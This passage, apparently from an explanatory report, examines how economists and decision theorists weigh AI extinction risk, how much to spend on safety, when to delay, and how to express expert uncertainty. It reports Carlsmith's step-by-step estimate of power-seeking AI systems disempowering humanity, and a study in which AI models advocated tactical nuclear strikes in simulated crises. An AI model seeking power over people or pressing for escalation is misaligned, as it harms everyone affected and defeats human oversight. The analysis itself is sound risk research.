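Setting all four to 50% gives a risk of 19%. They offer such numbers as illustrations, not estimates of the true risk. They ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If γ is 1.5 and future wellbeing is discounted at 3% a year, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. The limit is 45% if γ is 1 and about one in 90,000 if γ is 2.

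At the same γ of 2, Jones would accept nearly 5%. Most of that gap comes from how the two models scale wellbeing. Jones chose his scale to match the American figure, which values a year of life at six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, people at that level already have 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so growth can add almost nothing, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. If we rescale their model to match Jones's figure of six years, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. This makes the 0.28% a poor guide to how much danger a government should tolerate.

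### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that someone will build the AI. Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

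That is the value of removing the whole risk, which spending may not achieve. In Jones's baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share of GDP falls to 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, because spending is less effective. It also falls, to 12.5%, if a year's GDP would remove 80%, because less spending is needed.

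Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones notes that at a 0.1% risk it doesn't, so the best amount to spend is zero. Solving his equation with the other inputs at their baseline values gives a threshold of about 0.24%, or about 0.2% if the danger is 20 years away.

In the forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2050 was 0.03% and the AI experts' was 1.1%. That difference matters a great deal in Jones's model, where the lower figure implies spending nothing on safety and the higher one implies spending around a tenth of GDP each year. Both groups could support the $1 trillion programme above because it would remove a tenth of the risk for a small fraction of what Jones assumes safety costs.

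Jones doesn't know the inputs, so he ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65%, and between the two in only about 2%. The average is not a recommendation, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which inputs are correct. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, summed up the modelling as pointing to at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones said he couldn't give the exact number, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

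Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers. With γ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing at 30% a year, that sacrifice would set consumption back only about seven years, so it is less extreme than it sounds. The 87.5% figure hardly depends on the scale of wellbeing. Even matching Jones's value of a year of life lowers it only to about 80%.

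They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research, and cite an estimate that it spent $50 million in 2020. But the 87.5% figure is a price for guaranteed safety, which no one offers. Their model has no term for how much risk a given sum would remove, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend.

The economists took some of their inputs from data and had to assume the rest:

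| Model | Taken from data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | value of a year of life, consumption, past growth | growth with AI, risk of extinction, fall in death rates |
| Jones on spending | value of a life, consumption | risk of extinction, how much money can remove and how fast, years until the danger |
| Growiec and Prettner | past growth, growth of computing power, usual range of γ | that the economy could grow as fast as computing power, scale of wellbeing |

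All three models also assume a decision-maker who counts everyone's losses. A company that expects its rivals to build the AI anyway may reason differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally. The danger then cancels out of each competitor's decision about when to deploy, so increasing it doesn't slow the race. Companies may therefore have to be compelled to follow policies that pass a cost-benefit test for the world but not for them.

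### Tiny probabilities and future people

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile, because the reward is infinite. Critics of extinction-risk arguments object that they use the same reasoning, since a large enough loss multiplied by even a tiny probability can justify any policy.

A tiny probability of extinction cannot justify unlimited spending if the loss is finite. If the loss is valued at $8,300 trillion, removing a one-in-a-billion risk entirely would be worth $8.3 million. In Jones's model, the best level of spending is zero at a risk of 0.1%, which is one hundredth of the figure that Hubinger and others have given. A 1% risk of extinction is not tiny, any more than a 1% chance that a dam will burst.

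The objection is stronger when a policy changes the risk only slightly. A $1 billion grant that lowers the risk by one in a million would save 8,300 expected lives, worth $8.3 billion, so it easily passes the cost-benefit test. But nobody can distinguish that grant from one that has no effect, or from one that raises the risk by one in a million by helping a careless developer.

Pascal's problem returns in full if we count everyone who might be born. *The economics of human extinction*, a 2026 lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, published by the Australian Treasury, cites an estimate of a billion billion future people for each of the roughly 100 billion who have lived so far. On that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred billion billion would save a billion expected lives, which would justify almost any sacrifice today.

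Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments should not rely on the longtermist argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Even if the US government counted only the lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, a $1 trillion programme that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would break even if that risk were about 0.3%.

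Discounting future lives keeps their total value finite but has odd results. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. A compromise is to count a limited number of future people. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population, his estimate of optimal spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

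Caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones lowers the discount rate in his growth model and assumes that AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. This result assumes the choice is now or never. A society that declined the risk might still halve its death rates a century later by safer means, and with little discounting it would lose almost nothing by waiting.

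### Heavy-tailed losses

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that a cost-benefit calculation can break down even if it leaves out future generations. His "dismal theorem" was about climate change, where warming could be far worse than the central forecasts. If the probability of a loss falls too slowly as the size of the loss grows, the expected loss is infinite, and the calculation would justify any finite cost to prevent it.

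A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose people in the future will have some fraction c of today's consumption, and the chance of their having less than c is cᵏ, where a larger k makes disasters rarer. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth 1/c² times as much to them as to us. Averaged over all the possibilities, it is worth

k / (k − 2)

times as much. If k is 3, that is 3. If k is 2.1, it is 21, and if k is 2, it is infinite, so we should give up almost everything to leave them one more dollar. Yet the chance of losing over 90% of consumption is 0.8% when k is 2.1 and 1% when k is 2. No record of past disasters could tell us which is right.

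The infinity arises because the model lets people become poorer without limit and go on living. Extinction ends that decline, so if each life has a finite value, the total loss has a ceiling and the calculation gives a finite answer. But the answer may depend heavily on where the economist puts the ceiling, as the break-even probabilities did when the value of a life rose from $1 million to $10 million. The theorem is a good reason not to trust a calculation that leaves out the worst outcomes. It doesn't show that AI risk has a heavy enough tail for the theorem to apply, and Leigh notes that Jones's results don't rely on the theorem.

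### What a delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long a leading voice on the dangers of AI, thinks that people who want to stop it forget how many will die without it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if

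(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for rushing towards superintelligence "abhorrent". At a 96% risk of extinction, average life expectancy rises only because a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years outweighs the near-certainty that everyone soon dies. Most people would refuse that bet for themselves, let alone for their children. The paper also compares building superintelligence with never building it, an option few governments would choose if they could build it more safely later.

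Bostrom's figures for a delay are more useful. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. At $1 million a life, the delay costs $62 trillion. Adding that to the slowdown's $50 trillion cost would raise the slowdown's break-even probability from 6% to 13.5%. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths in its first years, the break-even probability would be about 6.8%.

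This also explains why the best delay depends on how fast safety research progresses. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of delay lowers it by four points and the eighth by 0.8, so developers should wait about eight years. If research removes nine-tenths each year, two years are enough. If it removes only a fiftieth, the first year lowers the risk by only 0.4 points, and waiting loses more lives than it saves. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and the best delay in his results is usually shorter than ten years unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. His results would favour longer delays if he also counted future generations, who lose little when superintelligence arrives a decade late.

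### Waiting for information

A delay can also give people time to learn how dangerous AI is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and that some industries will be unable to give up once they depend on it. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that it is, in which case disaster strikes at a rate of 20% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is the disastrous kind has fallen to about 1.5%.

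Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first, starting in the industries where it could do least harm, and speed up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If its harms grow with its abilities, a disaster would be worse, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits still to come.

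Their model assumes that society learns about a technology's harms at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Gans (2024) shows that if people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it, faster adoption can be better, especially when they can reverse the adoption. Learning through use is plausible for harms such as disinformation or lost jobs, but much less so for extinction, which nobody can reverse or learn from. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety if the danger begins only with superintelligence, because weaker systems would seem safe whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

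Research during a pause may be a better source of information. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats another month's pause as worthwhile if the knowledge gained reduces the risk from later development by more than the extra month adds. With the paper's starting values, the reduction is about 50 times the added risk, but those values describe a hypothetical laboratory.

A government can also delay adopting a policy while AI development continues. Suppose a minister thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 14%, and a year of testing would reveal which. Her average is 8%, above the 6% at which the $50 trillion slowdown breaks even, so by that measure she should adopt it now. But if the risk is really 2%, the slowdown would cost $50 trillion and save only $16.6 trillion. Waiting gives her an even chance of avoiding that $33.4 trillion loss, a chance worth $16.7 trillion.

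The same year could also let developers take an irreversible step, such as releasing a dangerous model for anyone to copy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same conflict in climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when they learn slowly and a tipping point may be near. For the minister, $16.7 trillion is the value of 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk. If waiting a year would add more than 0.2 points, she should begin the slowdown now, although there is an even chance that the test would have shown the slowdown wasn't worth the money.

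## Stating ignorance separately from likelihood

Suppose one adviser has good evidence that the risk of extinction is 8%, while another thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 14%. Both would report 8%, and a minister who heard only that figure could not tell which estimate a year of testing might change.

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wants AI experts to state their ignorance separately from likelihood. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), he recommends that policymakers keep asking how probable a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

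### The half-seen die

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. He asks three questions about the next roll:

- How sure can you be that a star will come up? Only one side definitely has a star, so the answer is 1/6.
- How likely is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
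- How plausible is a star? Two sides are definitely blank, but the other four have or might have a star, so the answer is 4/6.

The answers differ because you face two kinds of uncertainty. Randomness is not knowing which side will land face up, and ignorance is not knowing what is on the sides. Looking at every side would remove the ignorance, but the roll would be as random as before.

Lohn thinks uncertainty about an AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance rather than chance. He cites a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That figure describes chance, because the models' behavior varies from one simulation to the next. The ignorance is about how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to an AI's advice, which nobody knows.

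In evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, the 1/6 is the Belief in a star and the 4/6 is its Plausibility. Belief is the weight of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it, here 1 − 2/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. Once you have seen all six sides, both figures equal the ordinary probability.

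Lohn writes an expert's state of knowledge as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, where the event is rolling a star instead of a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

When evidence partly supports a claim, the remaining weight can go to ignorance rather than to the claim being false. Suppose Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has 80% Belief in his guilt but no evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to name the murderer. The triplet for guilt, innocence and ignorance is [0.8, 0, 0.2]. To give an ordinary probability of guilt, the jury would have to guess how often unreliable witnesses are right by accident.

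### What a 25% estimate could mean

The worried experts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration began with a median estimate of 25%. Lohn shows that very different states of knowledge could produce an estimate like theirs. His formula for converting a triplet into a probability, p = C/(C + N), leaves out ignorance.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
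| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert who says "25%" with no ignorance means that either outcome is possible and that more research wouldn't improve the estimate. An expert who says "25%" with 99.6% ignorance has hardly any evidence, though three times as much of it points to safety as to catastrophe. The second expert gives a minister much more reason to fund research. Lohn suspects that some people who say "25%" instead mean they have a fair amount of evidence for catastrophe and none against it. Their triplet would be [0.25, 0, 0.75], and they would be reporting Belief but calling it probability.

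He also shows that the sceptics and the worried experts could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gets a probability of 0.1%, and a worried expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gets 25%. They would disagree only about how strong the case *against* catastrophe is. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn takes their arguments as a sign that their Beliefs differed.

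An expert on AI seems to have no clear way to arrive at a number like 0.996. Anyone can count the sides of a die they haven't seen, but the expert doesn't know how much relevant evidence exists. Lohn suggests asking what fraction of the necessary information the expert has, but that seems at least as hard to answer as the original question. His main aim is clearer communication, and he accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable" and may be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

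### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining what several experts say. In Lohn's example, expert A is 15% confident in catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. Suppose each treats the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst starts by multiplying every part of A's triplet by every part of B's:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
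|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.68. They contradict each other in the other two cells, so the total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29.

Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Under Yager's rule, the analyst adds the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The Plausibility of catastrophe is therefore 4.2% under Dempster's rule and 32% under Yager's.

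Discarding the conflict makes sense when a contradiction can only be an error, as with two garbled copies of the same message. Yager's rule seems better suited to AI, where a contradiction between two experts may well mean that neither understands the subject.

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts disagree strongly. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made this objection famous with a medical example, adapted here to AI. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone and gives the other 1% to permanent disempowerment. Another is 99% sure that all will go well and gives the other 1% to permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment is the only outcome that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict, makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule instead assigns 99.99% to ignorance.

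When the experts admit some ignorance, the analyst multiplies in the same way, but where one expert doesn't know, the analyst keeps the other's evidence. Lohn works through two further cases. In the first, the experts have no evidence against catastrophe, so all the weight they don't put on catastrophe goes to ignorance. In the second, they have evidence against it, but the analyst considers them only 30% reliable and moves 70% of the weight to ignorance.

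| How the analyst reads "15%" and "20%" | Dempster: Belief and Plausibility | Yager: Belief and Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| The rest is evidence against | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
| The rest is evidence against, experts 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

The choice of reading changes Belief far more than the choice of rule. This supports Lohn's advice to ask experts about the evidence on both sides, because an analyst who has only the experts' percentages must guess which row applies.

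A more basic problem with Dempster's rule is that it gives 4.2% here, even though neither expert said less than 15%. Lohn explains that both experts were providing evidence against catastrophe. That is true only if 50% is the neutral starting point, so that any lower estimate counts as evidence against it.

Suppose instead that both experts started at 1%, and that each then found separate evidence of danger, which raised A's estimate to 15% and B's to 20%. A's evidence multiplied the odds by about 17.5, and B's by about 24.8. Someone who started at 1% and learned of both pieces of evidence would reach odds of

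(1/99) × 17.5 × 24.8 ≈ 4.4,

or a probability of about 81%. The experts' stated percentages are the same in both calculations, but the combined risk is 4% in one and 81% in the other.

All of these calculations assume that the experts have separate evidence. AI experts have often read the same papers, and in that case Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. The analyst multiplies the square roots of the two experts' figures for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For A and B, with no ignorance, this gives about 17%, which is between their estimates. This is the safest of the methods for published p(doom) figures, but an analyst learns little more from it than from an ordinary average.

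### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn's formula for converting triplets into probabilities breaks down when there is no evidence against catastrophe. For [0.15, 0, 0.85] it gives

0.15 / (0.15 + 0) = 1,

which makes catastrophe certain, although the expert is 85% ignorant. Even [0.0001, 0, 0.9999] would give a probability of 100%.

A common alternative is to split the ignorance evenly between the possible outcomes. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) attributes this approach to Philippe Smets, who thought people should use Belief to weigh evidence but construct a probability from it when they have to make a decision. For the same triplet, the probability of catastrophe is

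0.15 + 0.85/2 = 0.575.

That is more sensible than 100% but still very high for an expert who knows so little. Splitting also undermines one of Lohn's main examples, because it turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 49.9% instead of 25%.

The result of splitting the ignorance equally among outcomes depends on how finely the analyst divides them. If the analyst counts extinction and permanent disempowerment separately rather than as a single "catastrophe", two of the three outcomes are catastrophic. Two-thirds of the ignorance then goes to catastrophe, and its probability rises from 57.5% to about 72% without any new evidence.

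*Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) offers a better conversion. Pearl points out that someone who says "I think it's true but I'm only 20% sure" expects listeners to become more confident, even if they started at 50%. He therefore treats such a statement as an instruction to update. In his conversion, evidence that supports a claim to degree p multiplies the claim's odds by 1/(1 − p).

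For [0.15, 0, 0.85], the multiplier is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. A minister who thought catastrophe 1% likely would move to 1.2%, and one who thought it 50% likely would move to 54%. So an expert who knows very little changes the minister's estimate only slightly, as one would hope. But this method works only if the minister already has an estimate, and Lohn wanted to avoid forcing anyone to invent one.

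### Pearl's sandwich

Pearl interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim. His main criticism is that a decision usually depends on the probability that the claim is true. For example, a technician deciding which part of a circuit to replace wants to know which part is likely to be faulty, whether or not the evidence proves it.

He illustrates the difference with an example in which Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter has to guess which. Peter has no idea, so he will toss a fair coin, guessing ham on heads and turkey on tails. Mary will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter is right.

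Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails would prove Peter right while the sandwich remains a secret. If Mary reveals that it is ham, heads would prove Peter right, so Paul's Belief rises to 50%. The same happens if she reveals that it is turkey.

Someone who made decisions by Belief would therefore pay to find out what was in the sandwich, even though the answer couldn't change Paul's chances. A government that funded AI research this way could waste money on studies that would change its Belief in the same way whatever they found. Pearl concludes that Belief can't directly guide rational decisions. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, a published reply, accepts his argument under its assumptions but questions whether a measure of belief always needs a meaning independent of the reasoning process.

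Lohn calls Pearl a frequent critic and quotes him as saying that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the next sentence of his abstract, Pearl says that the available methods for turning that evidence into decisions can't use this richness.

Provability matters in some decisions. A jury should not convict someone who is merely likely to be guilty, and a government that wants to ban new models may owe the public evidence closer to proof than to a hunch. Belief could be a reasonable measure of how strong the government's public case is, but it is a poor measure of how much danger people are in, because a danger can be large before anyone can prove it exists.

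### Choosing when the gap is wide

Suppose a minister has the triplet that Yager's rule produced, with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The $50 trillion slowdown discussed earlier, which cuts the risk by a tenth, breaks even at a risk of about 6%. She would reject the slowdown if she went by Belief and adopt it if she went by Plausibility. If both figures were on the same side of 6%, she would make the same choice using either one.

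Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" could motivate stronger policies. They shouldn't do so by themselves, because a person who knows nothing must give 100% Plausibility to every claim and to its opposite. That person would find it just as plausible that a slowdown in AI development prevents a catastrophe as that it causes one by handing the lead to a careless developer.

Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under complete ignorance, and they conflict. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, compares them using four investments whose returns depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs:

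| Investment | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Which rule favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | best worst case |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | smallest possible regret |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | best best case |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | best average, or best midpoint between worst and best |

Regret is the difference between what the best choice for a scenario would have paid and what the investor gets. Each of the four investments is the right choice under at least one rule.

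Some of the rules also make choices that depend on things that shouldn't matter. Denœux splits scenario 1 into two versions, one with life on Mars and one without. The returns don't change, but scenario 1 now counts twice in the average, so investment 2 overtakes investment 4. When Denœux adds an option that pays 0, 100 and 0, the regret rule switches from investment 2 to investment 4, even though it ranks the new option below both.

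*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1986), is the best-known defence of the worst-case rule for people who can narrow the probability to a range. It begins with a puzzle from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball prefer to draw from urn A, whether they have to bet on red or on black.

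No single probability of drawing red from urn B explains this. Preferring A when betting on red implies that red is less than 50% likely in B, and preferring A when betting on black implies the same about black, but the two must add up to 100%. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities for urn B and judge each bet by the probability that makes it look worst. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, including a dislike of uncertainty, will choose as if following this rule.

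A minister who used this rule with a range of 2% to 14% would treat the risk as 14%. Cutting that risk by a tenth would be worth about $116 trillion at $1 million a life, so she would adopt the $50 trillion slowdown. She would do the same if the range ran from 0.001% to 14%, because only the top of the range matters. But if she also thought the slowdown might raise the risk from 14% to 16%, the worst case would be 16% with the slowdown and 14% without it. She would then reject the slowdown, even if she had only a flimsy reason to think it would backfire. The rule is therefore easy to manipulate, because either side can win by getting a frightening enough possibility added to those she considers.

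*Objective and Subjective Rationality* makes a more useful distinction for policy. A choice is "objectively rational" if it is better under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if only its worst case is better. If all the credible estimates lay between 7% and 20%, and everyone agreed that the slowdown would remove a tenth of the risk, the slowdown would be objectively rational, and the experts' disagreement about the risk wouldn't change the decision. With a range of 2% to 14%, it is only subjectively rational, and the minister should say openly that she is choosing to be cautious.

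### The Bayesian reply

Many decision theorists think the minister should reduce her range to a single number. They are Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that a rational person revises with evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range always implies a single estimate.

Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble, and you must choose between two urns that look the same. In one, 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other, 80% are. Your chance of winning is 60%. If you acted as though it were lower, you would be treating the 40% urn as the more likely pick, which you have no reason to do. If you thought you were twice as likely to pick the 80% urn as the 40% urn, your chance would be 67%.

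Friedman and Zeckhauser apply this to the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him estimates ranging from 30 or 40% to 95% that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. He complained that they were adding confusion rather than certainty, and settled on about 50%. But the average of four of the estimates, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, is 69%. The lowest figure also deserved less weight, because it came from a team told to argue against the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser think caution belongs in judging how bad each outcome would be and should not alter the probabilities.

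This is a strong answer to the claim that ignorance makes probabilities unnecessary. But a minister's choice about the slowdown implies only that she puts the risk above or below 6%, so she can choose without settling on a precise figure.

Reducing a range to one number is also harder for extinction risk than in the bin Laden case. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend the midpoint when no part of a range seems more plausible than another. For a range from 0.12% to 20%, roughly the final medians of the sceptics and the worried experts, the midpoint is about 10%, which makes the slowdown worthwhile. But someone unsure of the order of magnitude might think the risk is as likely to lie between 0.2% and 2% as between 2% and 20%. Weighting the whole range that way gives an average of about 3.9%, and the slowdown isn't worthwhile. The single number therefore depends on how the range is weighted, and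 the experts' disagreement is in large part about that weighting.

### Three kinds of confidence

Even a strict Bayesian needs to know more than the average probability. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how much further work would change the estimate.

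American presidents have had to weigh all three. In 2007, intelligence officials were virtually certain that a Syrian site called al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the programme's other parts. The head of the CIA told President Bush that the assessment was low-confidence, and Bush decided not to attack. He also had time to wait, since the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon. Obama's advisers agreed much less about whether bin Laden was in Abbottabad. But by spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to learn more, and waiting longer risked letting him escape, so Obama ordered the raid.

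Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials separate these ideas. They gave 223 national security professionals three invented decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, and randomly varied the probability of success and each part of confidence. On a seven-point scale, support for gathering more information averaged 5.2 to 5.3 when analysts said that more work could change their estimate, however much they disagreed. When more work was unlikely to change the estimate, support averaged 4.3 if the analysts largely agreed and 5.0 if they didn't. So disagreement made officials more inclined to wait even when they had been told that they would probably learn little by waiting. That may be politically prudent, but delaying a decision about AI could do harm if the extra time brings no new evidence.

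Confidence in extinction estimates is low in two of the three senses, because the evidence is weak and reasonable people disagree enormously. It may be higher in the third, because the adversarial collaboration found no question resolving by 2030 that was likely to narrow the disagreement much. An estimate that is unlikely to change soon is not more trustworthy as a result, but a minister has less reason to postpone a decision until a better estimate is available.

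A single confidence level can hide the difference between how likely a claim is and how sure analysts are of that likelihood. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the phrase could have meant that the claim was 90% likely, or that it was 60% likely and most analysts agreed on that figure.

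The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, avoids some of this confusion by reporting confidence separately from likelihood. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, it asks scientists to consider both the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Climate scientists can have detailed simulations and still disagree because their models differ. Under this approach, estimates of 0.1% and 20% for the risk of extinction from AI would probably both carry low confidence. That would be a useful warning to a minister who saw only one of them, but it wouldn't help her choose between them.

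### Harms that nobody has listed

Everything so far assumes that people can say what might happen, but Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that for advanced AI they can't. When regulators assess a new drug, they already know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a harder situation, in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues think AI is harder still, because it could cause harms that nobody has thought of. People also tend to assume that the worst disaster they know of is the worst that could happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

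Carpenter and colleagues base their remedy on terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over central Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers could calculate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write equally detailed scenarios of AI disasters and an independent group of underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would publish the results and commission the next scenario, building up a collection over time.

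Despite this argument, a person can still assign a p(doom) without listing all the ways everyone might die, because "everyone dies" and "someone survives" cover every possible future. The difficulty arises when someone tries to build an estimate from particular causes, or to check that a policy covers them all. Adding up the probabilities of the scenarios people have thought of gives at best a minimum for the total risk, and nobody can say how much the remaining scenarios would add.

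Writing scenarios may also distort the probabilities, although Carpenter and colleagues expect that attaching numbers to specific stories will restrain excessive pessimism. In AI Impacts' survey, mentioning loss of control seems to have doubled researchers' median estimate. A vivid story with street names could have a stronger effect, and separating the writers from the underwriters would not prevent it, because the underwriters would still read the story. Underwriters also have experience pricing damage to buildings and injuries to workers, so their estimates are likely to be much better for an AI-assisted attack on one city than for human extinction.

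## Estimates built from a chain of steps

Forecasters who find human extinction too large an event to estimate directly can split it into smaller events, estimate each one and multiply. If doom requires events A, B and C to happen in turn, then

P(doom) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The formula holds even when the events are closely related, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier events have happened.

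### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report concerns AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation and outperform people at important tasks.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
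| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates could find no published account of which steps had changed. Without one, a reader can't tell what Carlsmith had learned.

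Readers can use the chain to find where they disagree with Carlsmith. Someone convinced by recent AI progress that such systems are certain by 2070 would change the first step to 100%, but this raises the total only to 7.9%. Carlsmith's total is low mainly because of the two steps he puts at 40%. If both were certain, the total would be 32%.

### Ways to survive

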